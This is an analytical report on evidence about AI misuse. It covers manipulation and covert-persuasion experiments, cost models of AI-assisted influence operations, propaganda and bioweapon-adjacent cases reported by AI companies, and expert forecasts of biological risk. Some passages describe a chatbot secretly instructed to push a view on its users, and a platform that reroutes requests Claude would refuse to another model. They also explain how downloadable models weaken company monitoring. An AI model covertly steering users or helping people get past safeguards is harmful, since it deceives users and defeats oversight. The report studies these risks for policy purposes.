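In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. They count influence as manipulation if it bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

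The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, when talking to one group. A second group talked to the same model with the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. A control group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers recorded changes in belief and whether people would commit money or take another step, such as signing a petition.

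In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent without those instructions. Yet the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour on policy about equally, and both generally did better than the cards. The model was most effective on investments and least on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

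Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more, but these correlations don't establish cause. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. Still, the experiment shows that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict how many people will change their minds. The same caution applies to automated tests of manipulative behaviour such as *CogManip* (2026), which covered 13 models.

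Akbulut and colleagues did not study AI as a tool for producing propaganda, so their results may not apply to someone who uses a model to write deceptive posts rather than to talk to each target.

### Experiments in the real world, and their ethics

Kreps and Kriner's experiment on US state legislators avoided one weakness of surveys, because the recipients did not know they were in a study. In 2020 the researchers sent about 32,000 emails on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. Students wrote half of them and GPT-3 wrote the rest, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Reply rates for the two sets of emails differed slightly overall but not on three of the issues, the researchers report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

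Legislators' offices evidently could not reliably tell machine-written letters from those written by people, even though the model that wrote them is now six years old. Someone could exploit this to make a fringe opinion look popular. However, the experiment measured replies and did not test whether any legislator changed position.

To be realistic, the experiment had to deceive people. Staff answered invented constituents, which may have taken time away from real ones. In the column *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*, Erickson (2023) objected to the experiment but wrongly said that AI had written all the letters.

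Sending a legislator a fake letter about taxes is also mild compared with what a hostile state might do. Researchers cannot spread false stories before an election to see who believes them. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking for tests that do some good, such as adding AI-written messages to the fake phishing emails that companies already send to train their staff. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, supplements and charities in their studies and told participants the truth afterwards. Such precautions are necessary, but they leave researchers with the least direct evidence about the most harmful campaigns.

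Asking for consent can change the result as well. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. The effects could be smaller if people ignore the chatbot, or larger if they do not know to be on guard.

### What happened when the persuasion was hidden

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants kept an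 unmodified chatbot, and after eight weeks some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject as part of a survey.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one, a shift too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

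One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. Abortion, by comparison, came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60 per cent had seen a mention.

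But the message's limited reach explains only part of the result. Even after adjusting for people who never received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more often but were no more persuaded. A typical hidden message contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and such a brief mention may be too weak to change many minds.

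Participants who got the hidden messages were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they did not use it any less during the study. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. It would also risk being caught, because anyone can compare a chatbot's answers over time.

This is good evidence against one threat model, in which a company or a rogue employee quietly changes the instructions of a popular chatbot. It is weaker evidence about an outside propagandist with fake accounts, who starts without millions of regular users but can seek out people already arguing about politics and has no customers to lose. The study may also understate what a propagandist could achieve, because Velez and colleagues tested deliberately restrained instructions and did not retrain the model to be more persuasive. On the other hand, they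 paid people to keep chatting, and they expect even smaller effects on polarised issues, though a one-point shift could still decide a close election.

### The cost of an audience

A campaign has to reach people and then persuade them, but the standard experiment measures only persuasion. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both. They first ran two experiments with about 10,000 people and found that Claude chatbots were roughly as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a teacher's video each raised support for a pro-immigration policy by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about five points higher after five weeks. It made no difference whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI.

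The chatbots in the 2026 contest did better against people than Chen and colleagues' chatbot did, perhaps because they were newer and wrote far more. The earlier chatbot typically wrote about 260 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the 2026 chatbots wrote in one reply.

The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If each conversation has a 5 per cent chance of winning a lasting supporter, the cost is about $74 per supporter. Paying people to chat lowered the estimate to between $48 and $53. The estimate for ordinary video advertisements was $100.

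The apparent saving depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a video would be only 1 per cent as effective in the real world as in their experiment, while a chatbot would be just as effective. They had reason to be pessimistic about videos, since real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate them. But 1 per cent was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. At the median estimate of 14 per cent, winning a supporter by video would cost about $7, and winning one by chatbot would cost several times more.

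It would also be hard to reach many people this way. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Those who replied were less willing to engage than the paid survey participants, so the real effect may be smaller than the researchers assumed.

Opponents can also use AI to respond. During an election, someone who talks to one party's chatbot may then talk to its rival's. If both sides use equally good models, much of the effect could cancel out. AI persuasion is therefore most worrying when only one side has it, or when the other side doesn't know a campaign is under way.

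### What would a propagandist save?

Even if AI persuades no better than people, it may be worth using because it is cheaper. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models the cost difference for influence operations, which are organised and usually covert attempts to change what an audience believes or does. The model covers only the cost of writing short posts.

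The calculation is simple. Suppose a person has to check each AI draft before posting it. If checking a draft costs *r*, generating it costs *g*, and a share *p* of drafts are usable, then

cost per usable post = (*r* + *g*) / *p*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human-written post costs 40 cents, while an AI draft costs 1 cent to generate and 8 cents to check. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 9 / 0.5 = 18 cents, less than half the human price. If only one in five is usable, the cost rises to 45 cents and human writers are cheaper. The two methods cost the same when 9 / 40, or 22.5 per cent, of drafts are usable.

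Musser used more realistic inputs. From job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, Musser estimated that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, or an average of 44 cents a post. Musser assumed that people could check AI drafts two to ten times as fast as they could write posts, and ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of these values. On average, AI saved money once about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable. If at least 75 per cent were usable, it cut costs by about two-thirds, or some $3 million over ten million posts. For comparison, state-linked networks in several countries had each already posted millions of tweets.

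Musser assumes that each draft carries a small chance that the developer will catch the propagandist and close the account, after which a worker has to spend half an hour to two hours regaining access. In the invented example, suppose each closure costs $7. If the developer catches one draft in 1,000, this adds 0.7 cents per draft, and the cost of a usable post rises from 18 cents to 19.4. If it catches one in 100, the cost rises to 32 cents. At about one in 64, AI costs as much as people do, and the propagandist has no financial reason to use it.

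That deterrent is weaker if the propagandist can download a good model. Suppose a downloadable model, which nobody monitors, produces usable drafts 45 per cent of the time instead of 50. Each post then costs 9 / 0.45 = 20 cents, so monitoring can add only 2 cents a post to the cost of using a company's model before the propagandist switches. Musser similarly found that perfect monitoring would cost a ten-million-post campaign less than $250,000 if a downloadable model were 90 per cent as good, compared with as much as $3.5 million if there were none. When the downloadable model is equally good, monitoring adds nothing to the cost, though it may still help investigators identify who is misusing a company's service.

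### Bringing the cost model up to date

Cheaper computing since 2023 hardly changes Musser's result, because generating a post already cost a cent or two at most. The quality of the drafts matters more. Current models can probably write a usable short post nearly every time. If 95 per cent of drafts are usable, the cost per usable post in the invented example falls to about 9.5 cents, almost all of which is the wage of the person who checks the drafts.

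AI agents could remove most of this remaining cost. If a second model checked each draft for one cent, a usable post would cost about 2 cents, a saving of 95 per cent. The propagandist would have to accept some embarrassing mistakes, one of which might expose the whole network. Musser thought posting without human review was already workable in 2023 for a campaign meant only to drown out other voices.

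The saving on the whole campaign would be smaller. Musser notes that running a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If accounts and distribution add 60 cents to every post, the total in the example falls from $1.00 to 62 cents, a saving of 38 per cent. Agents might also learn to open and maintain the accounts, but they would have to get past the platforms' identity checks, which may become stricter as AI improves.

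Conversations follow the same pattern. A 14-minute chat, typical of the 2026 experiments, would cost about $1.17 with a person paid $5 an hour and roughly 5 cents with a chatbot. But if getting someone to start talking costs $3.63 in advertising, as it did for Chen and colleagues, the total falls only from $4.80 to $3.68, a saving of less than a quarter. Someone who can find an audience for free, for example by joining arguments on social media, would save a much larger share.

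Musser's model describes an existing propaganda outlet deciding whether to switch to AI. It leaves out people who could never afford a staff of writers but might start a campaign now that costs have fallen.

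## Who has actually tried to misuse AI for these purposes?

Governments, state broadcasters, marketing firms and a few people working alone have used AI in covert persuasion campaigns. Most of these campaigns reached few real people. No biological attacker is publicly known to have relied on AI. The closest cases on record involve trained scientists whose work could serve either medicine or weapons, and the company that discovered these cases could not tell which use the scientists intended.

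### How investigators find misuse

AI companies use software to look for signs of misuse in conversations, and their staff investigate suspicious accounts. A social media platform usually notices a campaign once its posts are circulating, but an AI company may see someone choosing the targets and writing the first drafts, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out. The company can't see what users do with the text elsewhere, so it relies on others to learn whether anybody read it.

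Open-source investigators work from public material. They compare posts, profile photographs and website registrations to work out which accounts are connected. In September 2025, for example, a group of supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Journalists also use leaked documents and testimony from insiders. One Russian activist helped expose the Internet Research Agency by taking a job there.

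Incident databases collect cases from all these sources. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, most of them based on news stories, and the OECD's monitor scans the news automatically. Both help researchers find kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to test for, but they are poor measures of frequency. A case that no journalist notices will rarely get in, and the count can rise simply because more journalists are writing about AI.

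Goldstein and Sastry asked three questions about observed use: what people used the system for, who they were and how often it happened. For persuasion, the records are fairly good evidence on the first two questions but poor evidence on the third.

### What propagandists used AI for

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6 (the widest public exposure).

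| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What they used Claude for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts and forged documents | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in several languages | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news for livestreams | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates | Reports, testimony for a UN meeting and files on politicians | 3 |
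| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company | Voter targeting and about 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia | 2 |
| Media workers for an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling people in Iran | 2 |
| An unidentified operator in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

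Much of this misuse is office work. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The Turkish company used Claude to build software for managing fake accounts. These operators mostly wanted more material, fewer staff and text that did not look machine-written. Persuasion experiments don't measure any of these benefits.

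The Iranian opposition group's operation most closely resembled the experiments with chatbots. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. A friend's account already has an audience that trusts it, which a stranger's chatbot lacks. Nobody has published evidence of whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

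Most of the operators already worked in propaganda, politics or marketing. The Kenyan operator used the same method to advertise retail brands. The person in Bangladesh is a better example of the newcomers whom Musser's cost model leaves out. This person used 29 accounts in rotation and a custom program to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they spread further.

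Operations that produced a lot of content often achieved very little. The French agency's fake news sites, for example, carried 8,913 or more articles between them, written in some 20 languages, yet Anthropic saw little sign that real people responded to most of those it identified. The Malaysian operation's own software recorded millions of views for one politician, but its customers could set how many artificial views a target should receive, so the figure is almost useless as evidence of a real audience.

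State-run radio and television, which already had audiences, carried the content that reached the most real people. This fits the cost estimates, in which finding an audience costs far more than writing the message. AI's contribution is hard to judge because Russian state media would have broadcast something anyway, and Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

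### Two campaigns that did better

*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, found no significant increase in their audiences from using its services. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI let operators produce more content and translate it better but did not solve the problem of distributing it, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

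By October 2026 some operators had found ways around that problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that pitched articles to news outlets around the world. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian campaign 4 on a six-point impact scale where few campaigns score above 2.

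The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre under an invented leader, Mia Clark. They also spread false stories, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply, which the government denied. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, though Johnson notes the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

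These ratings measure how far a campaign's stories travelled, not uplift. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people in Latin America did much of the research centre's published work themselves, apparently without knowing who employed them. ChatGPT helped the Russian operators forge "leaked" documents. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors. The campaign might have done nearly as well without ChatGPT.

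The evidence of impact is also indirect. An official denial shows that officials thought a rumour was worth answering, but not how many people believed it. Operators have a reason to exaggerate their success when reporting to superiors, so OpenAI looked into their claims. It found that stories planted in established media appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did, which suggests that a campaign's contacts with editors may matter more than which chatbot it uses.

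### How many campaigns go unnoticed?

Nobody knows how many covert propaganda campaigns use AI. Anthropic chose its nine cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. Nine is therefore a minimum for one company over nine months, and it can't be used to calculate a meaningful rate.

Comparing independent lists could give a better estimate of the number of campaigns, and ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Suppose an AI company finds 40 campaigns in a year, journalists find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The journalists have found 12 of the company's 40, or 30 per cent. If they also found 30 per cent of all campaigns, the total would be about 100, and about 42 of those would be on neither list.

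This method works only if one investigator finding a campaign doesn't make others more likely to find it, and in practice it often does. A tip from the open-source project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the Central African operation, and a tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan one. Shared tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. Campaigns careful enough to avoid one investigator may also avoid the others, which would also make the estimate too low.

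### Biological attacks before AI

Few people have attempted biological terrorism, and most of them failed. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with bacteria that cause food poisoning, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in the early 1990s, with no known casualties. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill.

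Aum failed to make an effective biological weapon despite its money, laboratories and science graduates. It had trouble obtaining a dangerous strain, producing it and spreading it, and at least one strain it released was harmless. The cult then turned to a chemical weapon, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The probable sender of the anthrax letters, by contrast, had spent years working with anthrax in a government laboratory. These cases suggest that practical experience mattered more than general scientific education, but two cases are too few to be sure.

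A base rate calculated from this record is very uncertain. These three cases in the 50 years to 2025 average about one every 17 years, but with so few events, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one every 81 years to one every six. The rate also depends on which events are counted. Including poisonings with toxins, such as the letters people have sent to US presidents, would raise it. Counting only attacks that started an epidemic would reduce the number of events to zero.

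The count of attacks also leaves out people who tried and gave up. Al-Qaeda began a small biological programme in Afghanistan before the 2001 invasion but is not known to have produced a weapon. The Global Terrorism Database, which lists attacks since 1970, excludes plots that nobody tried to carry out. Even a successful attack can go unrecognised. Health officials first blamed the Oregon outbreak on food handlers, and the attack was discovered only after the commune's leader accused former aides a year later.

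The historical record alone does not show why attempts are so rare, and forecasts of AI misuse depend heavily on the reason. Most terrorists may prefer guns and bombs, in which case better advice on making biological weapons would change little. Or some may want a biological weapon but think that making one is too hard, in which case AI could increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. Aum switched to chemicals after its biological efforts failed, which is some evidence that difficulty puts people off.

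### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support a biological weapons programme. It believed no company had published such evidence before. The company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of them intended harm.

The most worrying case began in May 2026, when Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered a virus in ways that might help it spread and evade the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The request came through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists and could send sensitive requests to another company's model if Claude was likely to refuse them. Anthropic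 banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

Another researcher spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Descriptions of the data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus.

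The other three cases met little or no resistance. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on weakening a virus, which took about an hour. A fourth researcher built a catalogue of natural toxins and software for improving them; the stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. A fifth redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, so the filter let most of the toxin work through.

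### Why suspicious research is not proof of a weapons programme

The same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and people who hide their location or the purpose of their work may have harmless reasons. Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries, so even a cancer researcher there would have to disguise their location to use Claude. Scientists also sometimes keep descriptions vague to protect unpublished work from rivals. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

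Because weapons projects are rare, warning signs are also likely to produce false alarms. Suppose that one in 1,000 projects in sensitive areas of biology belongs to a weapons programme, that every weapons project shows certain warning signs, and that 5 per cent of innocent projects show them too. Among 1,000 projects, one weapons project and about 50 innocent ones would show the signs, so a project that showed them would have about a 2 per cent chance of belonging to a weapons programme. That is about twenty times the chance for an average project, which is high enough to justify an investigation but far too low to support an accusation.

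Anthropic argues that an innocent appearance should not be reassuring, because most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist's sincerity is therefore weak evidence of what a government will do with the results. This is a fair point, but if open malice is taken as a sign of a crude attacker and innocent behaviour as a sign of a sophisticated one, no behaviour can count as evidence of innocence. Investigators need other evidence, such as how a researcher's institution is funded, what it buys and whom it reports to, and governments are better placed than AI companies to get it.

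Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

### What the cases mean for threat models about novices

The people in these five cases already had training, and at least some had laboratories and state support. They wanted AI to speed up their analysis, improve their study designs and help with writing. Most uplift studies and many safeguards, however, are based on the assumption that the main danger is a novice who needs to learn the basics. A trial in which novices fail to grow cells provides almost no evidence of how much AI helps people who are already trained.

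The cases support testing people with more training, but they are weak evidence that novices are not trying. A novice who openly asks for a weapon will probably be refused and banned, and the attempt may never appear in a case study. Anthropic's 30-day search covered state institutions, so it could not have found a lone novice. A state programme has more resources than a terrorist group, but the state may want a weapon for deterrence and never use it, so evidence that a state is building capability does not directly establish the probability of an attack.

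Security services can investigate people as well as their chats. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said on 13 October 2026 that the greatest concern about AI misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). MI5 had also caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre.

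MI5 has seen would-be attackers use AI for planning, but McCallum did not publicly describe a biological plot that used it. The speech's warning about biological weapons describes what MI5 worries about most. MI5 may have secret evidence for this warning, but outsiders cannot assess it.

### How detection distorts the record

Investigators catch careless people more easily than careful ones. Several of the Iranian propagandists, for example, gave Claude the names of their institutions and their own roles. If 50 careless and 50 careful groups misused AI, and investigators caught 80 per cent of the careless groups and 10 per cent of the careful ones, they would have records of 40 careless groups and five careful ones. Someone who studied only those records would conclude that 89 per cent of wrongdoers are careless, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

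Each company also sees only part of what people do. Threat actors may use several AI models at different points in an operation, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). One company may see someone polishing a harmless-looking report without seeing the questions that person asked elsewhere. Safeguards can make this worse by driving people to services with weaker monitoring, a switch the unauthorised biology platform made automatically. If a careful company finds fewer cases, misuse may therefore have fallen or moved to other services.

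The largest gap in the record is downloadable models, because no company monitors their use. This gap matters more for biology than for persuasion, because a propagandist eventually has to publish something, which investigators can find regardless of which model produced it. Someone planning a biological attack may leave no public trace until they buy equipment, confide in someone or carry out the attack.

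Companies also decide which cases to publish. Detailed cases make a company look vigilant and can support the policies it favours. Anthropic, for example, uses its biology cases to argue that companies should offer their most capable biology models only to verified users. But published cases can also embarrass the company or help others avoid detection. The number of published cases may therefore change from year to year even if the amount of misuse does not.

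### What zero attacks can show

A few years without an attack are weak evidence about whether AI has changed the risk of one. Suppose that before chatbots the chance of a serious biological attack was 2 per cent a year, and that AI has either left it unchanged or doubled it to 4 per cent. If the risk is unchanged, the chance of no attack in four years is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92 per cent. If the risk has doubled, the chance is still about 85 per cent.

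Four years without an attack are almost as likely if the risk has doubled as if it has not. Someone who initially thought the two equally probable should lower the probability that the risk has doubled from 50 per cent to 48. Ruling out a constant risk of 2 per cent a year at the usual 95 per cent level would take 149 years without an attack. Four years without one are strong evidence against very high estimates, since a risk of 60 per cent a year would leave less than a 3 per cent chance of seeing no attacks in that time.

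This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but the reasons people held back in the past may weaken. Anthropic has argued that advances in biotechnology may have removed some of the material obstacles that used to act as a "passive" defence. Models have also improved greatly within those four years. Attempts are more common than successful attacks, so counting them, including those that safeguards block, could reveal a change in the risk much sooner. AI companies and security services hold most of the records needed for such a count.

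## How much can expert forecasts tell us?

Researchers have the least data on the kinds of misuse that worry people most, so they also ask informed people to estimate how likely those events are. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting and combining these estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that some risk analysts regard expert judgement as the main way to reduce uncertainty about terrorism, because data on it are so sparse. But the estimates are still opinions, and researchers have found large errors on the few occasions when they could check them.

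### How elicitation works

Organisers first choose a panel. A virologist may know how difficult a procedure is without knowing how many people want to carry it out, so a panel on bioterrorism needs experts on terrorists as well as virologists. Security analysts also make mistakes, such as "mirroring", which Goldstein and Sastry describe as assuming that adversaries would misuse a system the way the analyst would. Many panels therefore include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

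The organisers then define the event precisely enough that everyone can later agree on whether it happened. This is difficult. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, one forecaster could not tell whether a question about disasters caused by bioengineering covered the spread of herbicide-resistant "superweeds". If two people read such a question differently, they may seem to disagree about the risk when they are forecasting different events.

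Panel members write down their first estimates privately, so that a senior or confident colleague can't sway them. They then share their reasons and revise their estimates, and the organisers combine the final figures.

A plain survey collects each expert's private estimate once. It is quick, but participants don't find out if they misread the question or forgot an important case. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, adds rounds in which the panel members, still anonymous, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons and then answer again. A forecasting tournament adds competition by rewarding the most accurate participants.

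The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 recruited 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists. "Persuasion" in the name refers to participants persuading one another. They made forecasts alone, discussed them online with others of the same type and could then revise them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The choice of panel can change an estimate a hundredfold. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction was 0.01 per cent among superforecasters and 1 per cent among specialists in biological risk. Participants answered this question only before and after the main discussions, so the gap is not evidence that debate failed to bring the two groups closer. Only seven of the 14 specialists completed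 the second survey, which makes their median sensitive to individual answers.

### Why the mean and the median differ

If nine people put the chance of an attack next year at 0.1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 20 per cent, the median, or middle answer, is 0.1 per cent, while the mean is about 2.1 per cent, 21 times as high. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so when most answers are close to zero, anyone who strongly disagrees can only give a higher one, which pulls up the mean.

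If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one who understands the risk, the mean, 2.1 per cent, is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention. But one person typing 20 instead of 0.2 could produce the same mean. The median protects against such slips because it ignores how high the highest forecasts are, but it does this even if the people who made them know something the others don't. A geometric mean, which in effect averages orders of magnitude, gives 0.17 per cent here. Policymakers should ask for the spread of answers along with any of these summaries.

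### The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

The best-known recent forecasting study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Its organisers called it the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. Of the experts, 78 per cent had doctorates and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute recruited some of the experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already take the risk seriously.

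The main question was how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute then asked how the answer would change in thirteen scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had a particular ability. These are some of the median answers from the experts:

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No stated condition | 0.3% |
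| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

Superforecasters started from a similar figure, 0.38 per cent, but raised it only to 0.7 per cent if AI matched the virologists' test score, whereas the experts' estimate rose fivefold. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about how much that score would raise the risk.

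The experts' median estimate of the risk of an epidemic was slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if a model scored highly on a written test. This is surprising, because being able to make a virus is much closer to an attack. The difference may be noise, or some experts may have thought that a model with such a high score would also help trained scientists. Either way, this is a reason to doubt that the panel had a settled view of how each ability would lead to an epidemic.

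The safeguards removed almost nine-tenths of the increase in estimated risk. They included protection against people tricking models into giving dangerous answers, and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. But the institute says the first measure also requires the leading models to stay closed. Downloadable models now do about as well as closed ones on the virology test, so governments would find it hard to create the conditions that the 0.4 per cent estimate assumes.

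None of these figures is the probability of deliberate misuse. The phrase "human-caused" can include laboratory accidents, as it did in a later survey by the institute. The answers also combine every possible culprit, from a lone attacker to a state. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model gave a median of 0.1 per cent a year for an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group, though with a lower minimum death toll.

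### When the future had already arrived

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most had predicted.

TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that recent developments in AI could mean human-caused pandemics were "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". That figure comes from dividing 1.5 per cent by 0.3 per cent, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the experts were forecasting 2028 in both cases and had not compared one year with the year before. Someone who expects an ability to take five more years may also assume that a model with that ability will be much better at everything else. If the ability arrives early without the other improvements, the test is a weaker sign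 of danger than that person thought, and the estimate of 1.5 per cent no longer applies.

A second survey suggests that forecasters did not increase their estimates fivefold. Some time after August 2025, when AI had already met the condition, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median of 0.3 per cent, the same as the first panel's estimate without any stated condition.

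The comparison is imperfect because the second panel had a larger share of superforecasters and companies had added safeguards in the meantime. But it gives policymakers good reason not to assume that experts' answers to a hypothetical question will match their estimates once the hypothetical event happens. Forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the panel gave 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as much.

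### A forecast that researchers could check

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices tried to complete three laboratory tasks with or without AI. The table shows the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
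| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel's forecast for the internet-only group was reasonable. If the true success rate were 12 per cent, a group of 76 people could easily do this badly by chance. But the panel's forecast for the AI group was badly wrong. If the true rate were 27 per cent, a group of 77 people would almost never have only four successes. Even at the superforecasters' 16 per cent, that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

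The trial ruled out the forecasters' belief that a large share of novices with AI would finish. The forecasters may have been less wrong about uplift. Their two medians imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

Virologists made the worst forecasts, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it is to learn. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new panels at random from the original members, the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the draws, but the usual significance tests showed no clear differences between the groups.

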